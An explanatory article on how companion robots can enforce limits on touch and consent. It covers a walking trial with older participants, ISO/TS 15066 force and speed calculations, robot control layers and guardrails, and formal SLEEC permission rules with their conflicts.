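# Enforcing touch and consent limits in companion robots

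## What a rule about touch asks of a companion robot

A companion robot is meant to keep people company or help them at home or in care. The early ones were mostly robotic pets. Several newer models have arms and hands, and researchers have built prototypes that wash, dress and lift people. Arms make robot-initiated touch possible, meaning contact that the robot begins rather than a person patting or holding it. The simplest rule for such contact is "ask before you touch", but a robot has to get a series of steps right to follow it.

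A hospital trial came close to the everyday case of a care robot taking an older person's arm. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance*, Leven, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) had TIAGo Pro, a humanoid on a wheeled base, accompany 24 people aged 68 to 88 along a ten-metre path in Heidelberg. Each participant walked once without contact and once in each of three holds. For each hold, the robot drove up, held out an arm and asked the participant to take its wrist, link arms or rest a forearm on it. It waited for contact, announced the start, and asked the participant to let go shortly before the end. An experimenter walking two metres behind steered the robot by remote control and kept it to at most 0.5 metres per second.

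This case was easy because the participant closed the gap and did the holding, so anyone who changed their mind could lift their hand. Suppose instead that the robot, with no operator controlling it, takes the person's arm because they are unsteady and need a firm grip.

### From request to release

A companion robot might plan to walk a resident to the dining room while holding her left forearm. If the software does not label that step as touching a person, no touch rule applies to it. More generally, *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) states that most planners that rely on a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, will produce a plan for any command, even a hazardous one.

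Next, the robot asks for permission, and its question has to make clear who may be touched, where on the body, for what purpose and for how long. If she says yes to "Shall we go to lunch?", she has agreed to lunch but not necessarily to a hand closing round her forearm. Even a plainly worded request can be unclear. When the robot in Heidelberg asked people to link arms, many were unsure where to put their arm, and they often only mimed the contact.

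Then the robot has to interpret the answer, which may be a nod, a silence or "in a minute". If it acts as if she had agreed when she had not, that is a false permission. Leven and colleagues planned to use a camera to read participants' emotions from their faces, but had to drop the idea because uneven lighting, distance and the participants' downward gaze led the software to mislabel many frames. Other programs did no better. People watch the floor when they walk, so other walking aids will probably have the same problem. Reluctance showed up in other measurements. With linked arms, participants kept towards the outer edge of the distance the pose allowed, and they rated the comfort of the contact at 3.5 out of 5, against about 4.5 for the other two holds. But the researchers found this afterwards, in group averages, so it doesn't show that a robot could detect one person's reluctance at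 the time.

After a person agrees to be touched, she shifts while the robot's arm is moving toward her, and its hand may brush her chest. TIAGo Pro tracked the people walking with it using laser scanners that sweep a flat plane 22 centimetres above the floor. The scanners detect legs, sometimes only one, and cannot locate an elbow. The robot's camera could have tracked the whole body, but it would have had to face the participant all the time, which the researchers thought would look unnatural.

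Once the hand arrives, it can grip too hard or in the wrong place. The forces in the trial were small, with medians between 5.9 and 14.3 newtons depending on the hold and a maximum of about 20 newtons, roughly the weight of two kilograms. The team calculated them from the twisting forces in the robot's joints, and had to choose beforehand where on the arm they expected the person to press. A robot with only that equipment could detect pressure without locating it exactly, and her consent depends partly on where the robot touches her.

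A person walking down a corridor with the robot may change her mind halfway. Withdrawal means taking back permission, by word, gesture or movement, before or during a touch. She might say "leave me", stiffen or pull. But a pull can also mean that she has stumbled, which is when the grip matters most. In the Heidelberg study, the robot's scripted lines covered the planned stop at the end of the path. During the walk, the experimenter judged how each participant was doing and set the speed to match.

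Finally, the robot has to let go completely, without dropping someone who is leaning on it. The hardware can fail to do this whatever the software has decided. The columnist Mala Bhargava, writing in Mint, describes a humanoid at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing that lost its remote connection, fell on its back and thrashed until staff pinned it down to switch it off. A permission rule would have been little help if the robot had been gripping someone's arm.

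### How hard, and whether at all

People often conflate two kinds of rule under the term "safe touch". A contact limit caps the force, pressure or speed of contact, whether or not the person agreed to it. A permission rule forbids a touch unless the person has agreed to it. A light stroke on the cheek of someone who does not want it satisfies any sensible contact limit but breaks the permission rule. If someone asks for a grip and it bruises them, the robot has followed the permission rule but exceeded the contact limit.

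The interview study *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025) distinguishes physical safety, which means preventing harm from contact, from psychological safety, which means avoiding stress and discomfort. Contact limits mainly serve physical safety and permission rules mainly serve psychological safety, though the two kinds of safety overlap in care. The study reports a concern that any unexpected fright could endanger frail residents, so even a soft touch may be physically risky if it is unannounced.

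The purpose of a touch also matters. Some touches do a job, such as steadying, washing or dressing someone, while others express affection or comfort. *Hey, robot! An investigation of getting robot's attention through touch* (2022) reviews research by Chen and colleagues, who found that people in a nursing setting responded more favorably to a robot cleaning their skin than to a robot touching them to give comfort. That is a reason for a rule to treat the two differently. But a robot can use the same movement to put a hand on someone's forearm whether it is steadying or consoling them, so applying such a rule requires access to the robot's plan.

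A robot does not plan accidental touch, so it cannot ask permission first. A permission rule that forbids such touch therefore cannot prevent it, and only collision avoidance and contact limits help.

Care tasks mix all of these. *PrioriTouch* (2025), a paper on adapting whole-arm contact to each user's preferences, cites research robots that give bed baths, help with dressing and transfer people. During a bath, the contact moves across the body for minutes at a time, so a single yes at the start doesn't settle consent for most of it. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019) considers human-robot interaction in general and raises the question of whether a robot may ever presume consent.

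### The layers of a robot, and where a rule can sit

A present-day robot runs several programs at once, at different speeds. The top layer is a planner, often a language model, that interprets speech and breaks a task into steps. Below it, a neural network called a vision-language-action model turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into limb movements. A motion controller converts those movements into motor commands and keeps the robot balanced. The bottom layer may be safety-rated hardware, meaning sensors and circuits with a failure rate assessed against a safety standard. The usual example is an emergency stop that cuts power to the motors.

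*Introducing Helix 02*, from the American company Figure, describes three layers of robot control. "System 2" interprets scenes and language and puts behaviours in order, "System 1" sets targets for every joint 200 times a second, and "System 0" handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. System 1 uses head cameras, palm cameras, fingertip sensors and the robot's sense of its own position, according to eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy*. System 0 is itself a neural network, and The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* reports the company's claim that this network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The change makes a touch rule harder to add and check, because an engineer can write a condition such as "unless she agreed" into code and an inspector can find it there, but a trained network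 has no such line.

| Layer | What it receives | Touch rule it can hold | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Speech, the task, a description of the scene | "Ask before taking her arm", including who and why | Exact positions and forces |
| Vision-language-action model | Camera images, instructions, sometimes touch sensors | Learned habits of approach, hard to separate out as a rule | Earlier conversation, unless the planner passes it on |
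| Motion controller | Joint positions and forces, distances | Caps on speed and force, a minimum distance | Who the person is and whether she agreed |
| Safety-rated hardware | A button, a few threshold sensors | Stop when a threshold is crossed | Any sense of what the touch is for |

Most proposals therefore put checks in more than one place. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues for guardrails (checks that can block an AI model's inputs, plans or actions) at two points. A "decision gate" screens plans before the robot commits to them, and an "action gate" constrains or alters motor commands before they take effect. In the corridor, the decision gate would reject "take her forearm" if no permission was on record, and the action gate would slow the hand as it came near. SafeGate, the system in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate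 & Task Safety Contracts*, can approve a command, reject it, or refer it to a human for clarification when critical information is missing. Referral seems the right response to a mumbled answer.

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) assigns norms to the planner, feasibility to the motion planner and collision avoidance to the controller, and warns that with this split, one layer can silently violate what another has guaranteed. For example, the planner might approve a touch on the forearm, but if the forearm is out of reach, the motion planner might direct the hand to the waist instead.

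Timing is the other difficulty. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) places checks that rely on language models in a slow loop that runs about once a second. A hand moving at half a metre per second covers 50 centimetres between two such checks, and half a millimetre between two cycles of a controller running at 1,000 per second. The survey's example of a rule that software can enforce is "Stay away from laptop", which one system translates into

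G(‖p_ee − p_laptop‖ > d_safe)

G means "at all times", p_ee is the position of the robot's hand, and the formula requires the distance between hand and laptop to stay above a safe minimum. A permission rule in the same style might read

G(not agreed → ‖p_ee − p_person‖ > d_safe)

so that the hand keeps its distance whenever the person has not agreed. Sensors can supply the distance many times a second. "Agreed" is harder. It is a predicate, a yes-or-no condition that the rule reads, and its value has to come from whatever part of the robot listens to the person.

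*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) makes the same division from the engineering side. Many safety constraints, such as collision avoidance, depend only on the robot's physical relation to its surroundings. Range and position sensors can check these without images or language, but they can't establish whether a person has agreed to be touched. A permission rule therefore needs a higher layer to establish that the person has agreed and a lower layer to hold the arm back until then. If the person withdraws permission, that change has to reach the lower layer in time to stop the arm.

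### What "reliably enforced" means

From here on, a touch rule counts as reliably enforced if it holds both in ordinary use, with the people who live with the robot, and under faults and manipulation. Someone other than the maker must also be able to check that it holds.

The Heidelberg trial gives modest evidence on ordinary use, because its participants were healthy, had no cognitive impairment, and walked a straight path with a robot under human control. Use with residents who have dementia or poor hearing would be a harder test.

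Faults and manipulation include a dead sensor, a dropped connection, a visitor who talks the robot into breaking a rule, and a person who takes over the controls. If a permission rule is enforced only in the planner, it may not apply to that person's commands.

Outsiders need error rates or access to the machine to check a companion robot, and makers have so far published little. The Decoder notes that Figure gave no error rates for its household demonstration and did not say how many attempts the footage took. ETV Bharat's *UBTech Launches U1 Humanoid Series To Bring Companion Robots Into Homes* (2026) reports that the Chinese manufacturer UBTech claims its companion robot recognises more than 20 emotional states with over 90% accuracy, but that nobody has independently verified this in real use. Even if the figure is right, up to one reading in ten would be wrong, and recognising that someone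 is sad does not establish that she wants a hug.

### Companion robots with arms in late 2026

The best-known home model is NEO, from the American-Norwegian company 1X. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and was due in American homes at the end of 2026, according to Chip.pl's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026). SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that the California factory is producing robots and that buyers outside the United States will wait until 2027 at the earliest. Fortune (2025) reported that a human operator remotely performed all of NEO's tasks in a press test that year. The company now says that NEO works autonomously by default, with remote "Experts" for chores it has not learned.

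According to 1X's product page, NEO weighs 66 pounds (30 kg), wears a cushioning polymer lattice, has no joints that can pinch, and scores below 250 on the head injury criterion (HIC), a measure of how dangerous a blow to the head is. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reports that the hands also have touch sensing and force control. These details concern how hard NEO touches people. 1X also says on the page that NEO "understands and responds to human gestures and expressions", but it states no rule about when the robot may touch a person or what it does if the person refuses. The omission stands out because 1X does restrict other things. SMARTmania reports that cooking is blocked at first, that owners can put rooms off limits, and that an Expert can connect only at a time the owner has scheduled and once the owner lets them in. 1X also promises to blur people in the Expert's view,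 which protects their privacy but might prevent the Expert from seeing someone refuse touch by shaking their head.

UBTech's U1 is closer to a companion in the everyday sense. It is built for conversation and does no chores. BGR's *Chinese Tech Company Reveals Robot Companions For Sale* reports that it has silicone skin, costs 119,800 to 990,000 yuan (about $17,600 to $146,000) and is for adults only. The article also describes an AI-generated promotional clip of a U1 holding the viewer's hand. The Free Press Journal's *This Newly Launched Humanoid Robot Doubles Up As A Personal Companion* reported that sales were limited to China, with first deliveries expected in mid-September. UBTech claimed more than 13,000 orders by early July. The launch coverage mentions no company rule on when the U1 may touch its owner.

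Tesla's Optimus is not yet on sale, and Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Elon Musk now expects the first customer deliveries in late 2027. Robots that touch people as part of care, including TIAGo Pro and the bathing and dressing prototypes, are in research trials. But the number of humanoids is growing quickly. China made more than 40,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times. Its industry ministry has proposed a mandatory standard that would require users to confirm intimate contact in advance.

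There are four competing views on how to restrict robot touch, though they can partly be combined. One puts limits on force and speed first. Another makes permission a formal rule enforced outside the AI. A third has a learned model judge when touch is acceptable, and a fourth holds that consent cannot be reduced to a permission setting. These views can be tested by asking whether a robot can recognise permission, whether it can avoid accidental contact, whether the rule resists manipulation, and whether anyone can show that the robot complies.

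## The view that limits on force and speed come first

Software that interprets people makes mistakes, as the face-reading programs in Heidelberg did, so a robot that relies on it to decide when to touch will sometimes take the arm of someone who said no. Safety engineers therefore start with the robot's body. If its arm is too light, slow and weak to injure anyone, a wrong decision by the planner leads to an unwelcome touch but not a broken wrist. A single cap on the arm's movement covers misheard words, badly trained networks and bugs in the planner, because they all act through the same arm. The cap also depends only on quantities that sensors can measure, such as speed and joint torque (twisting force), so enforcing it doesn't require interpreting what the person meant.

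Most people who argue for this view work on factory robots. Roberta Nelson Shea, who is responsible for product safety at the robot maker Universal Robots, chaired a robot safety committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). According to the author's note to her article *Warning! Explicit Content*, she led the introduction of ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 technical specification that limits how hard a robot may press or strike a person. In academic robotics, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) reconstruct those limits in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* and argue for building safety around the energy a robot can pass to a body. They cite an earlier paper by Sami Haddadin and colleagues, "A truly safely moving robot has to know what injury it may cause".

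Zanella and colleagues also warn that a robot designed to work near people is not necessarily safe. A soft arm holding scissors is dangerous. The 2025 revision of the main industrial standard, ISO 10218, therefore applies "collaborative" only to a whole application, including the tool and the task, and no longer to a robot alone.

### From a pain threshold to a speed limit

The central method is power and force limiting. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, describe it as allowing the robot to touch a person, on purpose or by accident, and keeping the person safe by holding force and pressure below the level where injury is likely. Engineers derive a speed limit from these force and pressure limits in several steps.

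Setting a force limit first requires knowing how much force a body tolerates. Researchers at the University of Mainz applied slow, steady pressure to 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when it began to hurt. ISO/TS 15066 takes its limits for each body region from this study and from earlier German recommendations on acceptable forces. Because pain begins before injury does, Zanella and colleagues regard a pain threshold as a cautious limit.

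A collision lasts much less time than the pressure applied in the Mainz study, and tissue tolerates more force when contact is brief. The specification therefore doubles the limits for contacts shorter than half a second, except on the skull, forehead and face.

The next step turns force into energy. The specification treats the body part as a spring with stiffness k, measured in newtons per metre. Compressing a spring until it pushes back with force F stores the energy

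E = F² / 2k

Engineers then calculate how much energy a collision delivers. They model the robot as a mass m_R that approaches a body part of mass m_H at relative speed v. The body part gives way and speeds up while the robot slows down, until both move at the same speed. At that moment the tissue is at its most compressed, and the energy stored in it is

E = ½ μv², where μ = (m_R × m_H) / (m_R + m_H)

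The quantity μ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit:

v = F / √(μk)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for a robot arm bumping into a person's chest: a force limit of 140 N, a chest stiffness of 25,000 N/m and a chest mass of 40 kg. Doubling the force limit for brief contact gives 280 N. Under the specification, the robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus its payload, so an arm with 30 kg of moving parts and no payload has an effective mass of 15 kg.

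μ = (15 × 40) / (15 + 40) ≈ 10.9 kg

v = 280 / √(10.9 × 25,000) ≈ 0.54 m/s

At that speed the chest absorbs about 1.6 joules and compresses by about 11 millimetres. Because v is a relative speed, the arm can move at only 0.34 m/s if a person is leaning towards the robot at 0.2 m/s. A lighter arm, with an effective mass of 5 kg, could move at 0.84 m/s.

The same calculation for the 15 kg arm gives very different speeds for other parts of the body:

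| Body region | Limit for lasting contact (N) | Limit for brief contact (N) | Stiffness (N/m) | Mass (kg) | Highest speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 65 | 75,000 | 4.4 | 0.13 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 25,000 | 40 | 0.54 |
| Pelvis | 180 | 360 | 25,000 | 40 | 0.69 |
| Upper arm and elbow | 150 | 300 | 30,000 | 3 | 1.10 |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 | 320 | 40,000 | 2 | 1.20 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 280 | 75,000 | 0.6 | 1.35 |

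The hand and forearm allow the highest speeds because they are light and swing away when something hits them.

### What the formula assumes about the person

People in care spend much of the day in beds and chairs, where a limb often has no room to move. If a resident's forearm is resting on an armrest, it cannot swing away, so its mass in the formula is effectively infinite and μ equals the robot's own 15 kg. With the limit of 160 N for lasting contact, the highest speed is 0.21 m/s, about a sixth of the figure in the table. Zanella and colleagues found that ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit in such cases but still uses a formula for a body part that can move. For the forearm on the armrest, that formula gives 0.60 m/s, nearly three times the 0.21 m/s limit. The researchers conclude that the standard method may underestimate the danger, especially for the neck, hands and arms.

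Engineers can also disagree about which force limit applies. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (Kirschner et al., 2022) shows that the specification defines brief contact in two ways. One definition depends only on whether the body part can recoil, while the other also depends on how long the contact lasts. If a robot leans on a standing person for two seconds and she is free to step back, the contact is brief under the first definition but not the second. The permitted force differs by a factor of two between these readings.

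To move at a reasonable speed, the robot also has to identify which part of the body it might hit. Zanella and colleagues calculated limits for the Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm. The arm could approach a chest at about 1.5 m/s on average when the person could recoil. If it cannot distinguish a chest from a face, or a free limb from a trapped one, it has to stay at the worst-case limit of 0.10 m/s everywhere. A robot can remain safe without this perception, but it would be a very slow helper.

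A simpler rule lets the robot touch anything as long as it moves slowly. The final draft of the revised ISO 10218-2 included a reduced-speed mode that treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). The formula permits only about half that speed for contact between the 15 kg arm and a face, so a companion robot that wipes faces would need the lower limit.

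The greatest doubt is whether the limits protect frail people, because the Mainz volunteers were healthy adults. An 85-year-old with thin skin and brittle bones may bruise or fracture at forces that a healthy adult would barely notice, so it is less safe to assume that she would feel pain well before being injured. ISO/TS 15066 states that its data are limited and that the values may change.

The formula also describes collisions, but much of care involves holding, rubbing and guiding. Zanella and colleagues note that standards writers have paid little attention to prolonged contact, which can strain joints and muscles even if the force is never high. A robot that washes someone's back for ten minutes might stay within the limits and still leave the skin sore.

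### The standards for factories and homes

These limits were added to ISO 10218 in its 2025 revision, which took nearly eight years according to The Robot Report. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the new text with the old line by line. Power and force limiting is now part of the binding text of Part 2, which covers complete robot installations. The table of body-region limits is now in Annex M, unchanged. The annex is formally only guidance, but the binding text refers to it, and Hartmann and colleagues consider it essential for setting a robot's safety functions. Installers must now measure contact forces and pressures, and must carry out a specific risk assessment if the robot could touch someone's head or face.

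None of this applies in homes. ISO (2025) excludes places where the public or "non-working adults" have access, and Hartmann and colleagues list consumer products, healthcare robots and equipment for lifting people among the other exclusions. A maker of companion robots can use the numbers, but cannot claim conformity with ISO 10218 for a robot in someone's home.

Robots used in homes come under ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers "personal care robots", including mobile servants, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. It requires makers to design out hazards where they can, add protective measures against the rest, and tell users about the risks that remain. The second edition is more broadly titled *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. According to ISO's summary, its safety requirements take into account the conditions for physical contact between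 people and robots. It also adds information on functional safety, meaning how dependably the circuits and programs that protect people work. It does not cover industrial or medical uses.

In June 2026, ISO still listed the second edition of ISO 13482 as a final draft awaiting approval, so the 2014 edition was still in force. The new edition may have come out since then, because the testing company Intertek advertises a webinar on an "updated EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. The 2024 draft contains no requirements for transporting people, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Robotics*. If the final text is the same, the new edition will leave a robot that carries a resident from her bed to a chair outside both ISO 13482 and ISO 10218.

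ISO has begun to bring the two fields closer together with a working draft from April 2026 that sets out requirements common to service and industrial robots. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) lists the draft as *Robotics — Safety requirements*.

### Building an arm that cannot hit hard

Under the formula, reducing the robot's effective mass raises the permitted speed, so makers use light limbs and cover them with soft material. 1X does this with NEO's cushioning lattice. Makers now have another incentive to take this approach, because the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 created a class of very weak robots that face lower requirements for their control systems, according to IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy.

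A robot arm's posture also affects how much mass is behind its hand. An arm with more joints than it needs can reach the same point with its elbow in different places. Zanella and colleagues describe controllers that choose positions that reduce this mass when a collision is possible.

Padding absorbs energy that would otherwise go into the body. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, crashed three robot arms into a measuring device 2,250 times, with and without a protective skin. In brief collisions, the padding alone cut the force of impact by about 40%. They also added the padding as a second spring to the ISO/TS 15066 formula, which raised the permitted speed from 0.26 to 0.35 m/s for an arm with 30 kg of moving parts and a human hand that cannot move away. Some speeds that met the force limits in their tests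 were up to four times what ISO/TS 15066 prescribes, so they recommend measuring each installation instead of relying on the formula.

A controller can also make a stiff arm behave softly. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi used impedance control, in which software makes the arm respond to a push as though it were a lighter arm on a spring. In simulations of two robot arms, this let them move faster within the same force limits. But the arm loses this softness if the controller fails, while foam stays soft, so physical softness is worth more to anyone who wants safety that doesn't depend on software.

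#### Torque caps and contact detection

A torque cap limits how hard the arm can push once it is touching someone. Torque is force multiplied by distance from the joint, so a joint capped at 30 newton-metres can press with at most 60 N at a point half a metre away. Commercial arms offer such caps as settings. According to Svarny and colleagues, the second strictest of four presets on the UR10e from Universal Robots limits the tool to 120 N and 0.75 m/s, and requires the arm to stop within 300 milliseconds. Because 120 N is nearly twice the limit for a face, a maker cannot simply adopt a factory preset for a robot that will wash people.

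The joints can also detect contact. The controller calculates how much torque each joint should need to hold up the arm and move it. If the arm touches a person, the measured torque differs from this value, and the robot stops once the difference passes a threshold. Some arms estimate the difference from motor currents, while others, such as the KUKA LBR iiwa, have a torque sensor in every joint.

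The threshold determines how light a touch the robot can detect. Svarny and colleagues set the iiwa's at 10 newton-metres, which corresponds to a force of 20 N half a metre from a joint. That is about the highest force in the Heidelberg walking trial, so most of the contact in the trial would not have triggered a stop at that setting and distance. A lower threshold would catch gentler touches, but it would also cause more false alarms whenever the arm picked up a heavy cup or rubbed against a sleeve. This kind of contact detection works well for collisions but is poorly suited to detecting a hand resting on a shoulder.

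#### A stop that does not go through the AI

The last means of protection is a stop function that works without the planner or the learned model. A torque monitor, a contact sensor or a button triggers it directly, and the AI should not be able to prevent it. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-2 generally required such functions to reach "performance level d", which ISO 13849 defines as less than a one-in-a-million chance of dangerous failure per hour. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition sets a minimum level for each kind of safety function and requires checks against unauthorised changes to its settings. No vision-language-action model comes with a comparable figure for how often it misjudges a person.

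Svarny and colleagues describe the usual types of stop. In a category 0 stop, the robot loses power at once and every joint brakes as fast as it can. In category 1, the robot stops under power and then switches off. In category 2, it stops and keeps its power on while a safety system checks that it stays still. None of these requires the hand to open, so if a robot stops while gripping a resident's forearm, she may remain in its grip. For a companion robot, engineers would have to design a safe release as well as a safe stop. They would also have to account for two-legged robots, which can fall when they lose power, a problem Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation raises in ZDNet Korea's report on humanoid safety standards.

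An action gate can also overrule the AI without stopping the robot, by working as a safety filter that alters a command just enough to keep it within the limits. For example, if a learned model commands the hand to move towards a person's chest at 0.8 m/s, the filter could reduce the speed to 0.54 m/s. Many filters use a control barrier function, a mathematical condition on motion that keeps the robot inside a region defined as safe. Another method, the energy tank, limits the controller to a fixed budget of energy. Zanella and colleagues describe experiments in which a learning system worked under such a budget. They add that a robot can still jerk dangerously if it releases the whole budget at once, so it also needs a limit on power, the rate at which energy flows.

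### What passes every force test

None of these devices would prevent an unwanted stroke on the cheek. A stroke at 0.1 m/s with a force of 2 N reaches about 3% of the force limit for the face, stays below 0.13 m/s and puts too little torque on the joints to trigger a stop.

Tightening the limits would not help, because they are based on how easily each part of the body is hurt. The table allows the robot to approach the pelvis faster than the chest and to press the pelvis harder than the hand. Most people would rank those regions very differently if asked where a stranger may touch them.

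Force limits can also forbid a touch that the person wants. A woman who weighs 60 kg exerts a force of nearly 600 N on whatever holds her up. If she slips and the robot catches her by the upper arm, keeping to the 150 N limit for lasting contact would mean letting her fall. She might prefer a bruise to a broken hip, and might have agreed to that beforehand. This is a harder problem for the safety engineers than the unwanted stroke, because physical injury is their own subject. A robot too weak to hurt anyone cannot catch a falling person, and once a maker builds in enough strength to do so, safety again depends on software deciding when to use it.

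The engineers reply that preventing injury is the part of the problem that someone can certify. A laboratory can drive a robot's arm into a gauge, measure the force and compare it with a published limit, and a second laboratory can repeat the test. In Universal Robots' *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit*, Nelson Shea argues that if every maker can claim to meet the standard, "we can at least form a meaningful baseline comparison". She claims only a baseline, which leaves room for further rules about consent and protects people while others work out how to test those rules.

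That is a good reason to start with force and speed, but it does little to justify stopping there. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer dealt with standards or with social and ethical questions. This may be partly because collisions are much easier to measure than refusals.

Contact limits do help a permission rule directly in one way, by giving the person more time to refuse before the robot's hand arrives. At 0.13 m/s, the speed the formula allows near a face, the hand travels only 13 centimetres between once-a-second checks for a refusal.

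## The view that permission should be a formal rule enforced outside the AI

Contact limits cannot prevent a gentle touch that the person has refused. Another group of researchers wants to prevent it with permission rules that are enforced outside the AI. They write each rule in a fixed form and use software to check the set of rules for faults. The robot also runs a runtime enforcer, a separate program that monitors the robot's actions and changes or stops any that break a rule.

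*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process of developing and applying such rules, called SLEEC rules after the initials of the five adjectives in the title. The researchers consider principles such as autonomy and dignity too abstract to build into a machine, so they list what the robot can sense and do, and ask ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users to write rules in those terms. Then they check the rules, build them into the robot and verify that the design obeys them. Co-author Beverley Townsend of the University of York led the work on drawing up such rules, and co-authors Marsha Chechik and Lina Marsso build tools to check them.

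If any stage fails permanently, the project stops, which Calinescu and colleagues consider a good outcome. This standard is strict for touch, because a maker whose robot cannot sense whether a person has agreed would have to add that ability or remove the robot's ability to touch people.

The rules are only partly separate from the AI, because Calinescu and colleagues also want developers to train the robot on examples that follow the rules and examples that break them. But the guardrails stay apart from the rest of the software, so a care home could change a consent rule without retraining the robot.

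### When, then, unless

A SLEEC rule specifies an event and the response it requires, sometimes with a deadline. For example, a rule might require the robot to call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Rules can also depend on "measures", facts the robot can look up at any moment, such as whether the user is busy. An "unless" clause, or defeater, overrides the rule in stated circumstances.

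The standard example comes from Townsend and colleagues, and Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate it into logic. When a nursing-home resident asks the robot to open the curtains, it should open them. If she is undressed, it should leave them closed and explain why. If she is undressed and highly distressed, it should open them after all. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the rule becomes

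asks ∧ dressed → open

asks ∧ ¬dressed ∧ ¬distressed → keep closed ∧ explain

asks ∧ ¬dressed ∧ distressed → open

Exactly one line applies to each request, so the robot always has an instruction and never has two.

The translation took some care because "unless" means less than people usually assume. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" leaves open whether she attends when she is in Rome, since she might join remotely. Troquard and colleagues therefore follow the philosopher W. V. Quine and read "A unless B" as "if not B, then A". On that reading, "take her arm unless she refuses" does not forbid the robot from taking her arm when she refuses, so the rule needs an explicit "in which case" clause to forbid it.

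### A rule for taking someone's arm

The following touch rule is an illustration in the same format and does not come from a published robot:

```
when ForearmHoldPlanned then TakeForearm
  unless (not hasAgreed) then not TakeForearm
  unless personFalling then TakeForearm
```

If the resident has agreed, the robot may take her forearm. If she hasn't, it must not. If she is falling, it catches her with or without permission. The second line needs the words "not TakeForearm" because a clause that only required the robot to ask would let it take her arm while asking.

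Most of the difficulty is in "hasAgreed". To match the scope of permission, it has to mean that this person agreed to a hold on this arm, for this purpose, and has not changed her mind. Calinescu and colleagues describe consent as needing renewal over days or weeks. That may suit a data-sharing agreement, but permission for a touch can lapse within seconds.

A cautious engineer might prefer to start from a prohibition:

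```
when ForearmHoldPlanned then not TakeForearm
  unless hasAgreed then TakeForearm
  unless personFalling then TakeForearm
```

This looks equivalent and arguably safer, but the result now depends on how the software reads a chain of exceptions. Under Calinescu and colleagues' definition, any exception whose condition is true overrides the basic rule, so the robot catches a falling woman who never gave permission. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter nesting, in which the software considers a later exception only if the earlier one applies. Because the woman has not agreed, the software would never reach the exception for falling, and the robot would have to let her fall.

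*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) recommends replacing "unless" with a chain of "if", "else if" and "else" to avoid such ambiguity. That seems wise for a touch rule, since a nurse or lawyer reading the prohibition above would be unlikely to guess that it could forbid a rescue.

The rule also has no effect until its trigger occurs. If the resident trips while the robot is only walking beside her, the robot has not planned a hold, so it needs a separate rule triggered by the fall.

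### Finding faults before the robot moves

Writing norms in this form lets software search for situations where they fail. Calinescu and colleagues demonstrate this on ALMI, a project that used a TIAGo robot to help a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook pasta and to call for help in an emergency. The team chose these tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

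Two of ALMI's rules seem reasonable on their own. When the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. When it finds a person on the floor, it must call within four minutes, but if she does not assent, it must not call for four minutes. The paper's table of rules gives four minutes for this ban, as does the example here, but the paper's explanation uses three.

Suppose the robot finds a resident on the floor at noon and she does not want it to call anyone. It is then barred from calling for four minutes, until 12:04. If the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01, the fire rule requires a call within two minutes, by 12:03, so the robot cannot obey both rules. The same conflict occurs whenever the alarm sounds less than two minutes after the robot finds her.

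Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which always leaves time for the fire call. This makes the rules consistent but weakens the resident's refusal even when there is no fire, because the rule no longer prevents the call after one minute. An exception for smoke alarms would keep the four-minute ban in all other cases. The researchers present the shorter ban as only one possible repair. The software can detect that two rules conflict, but people have to decide which value takes priority.

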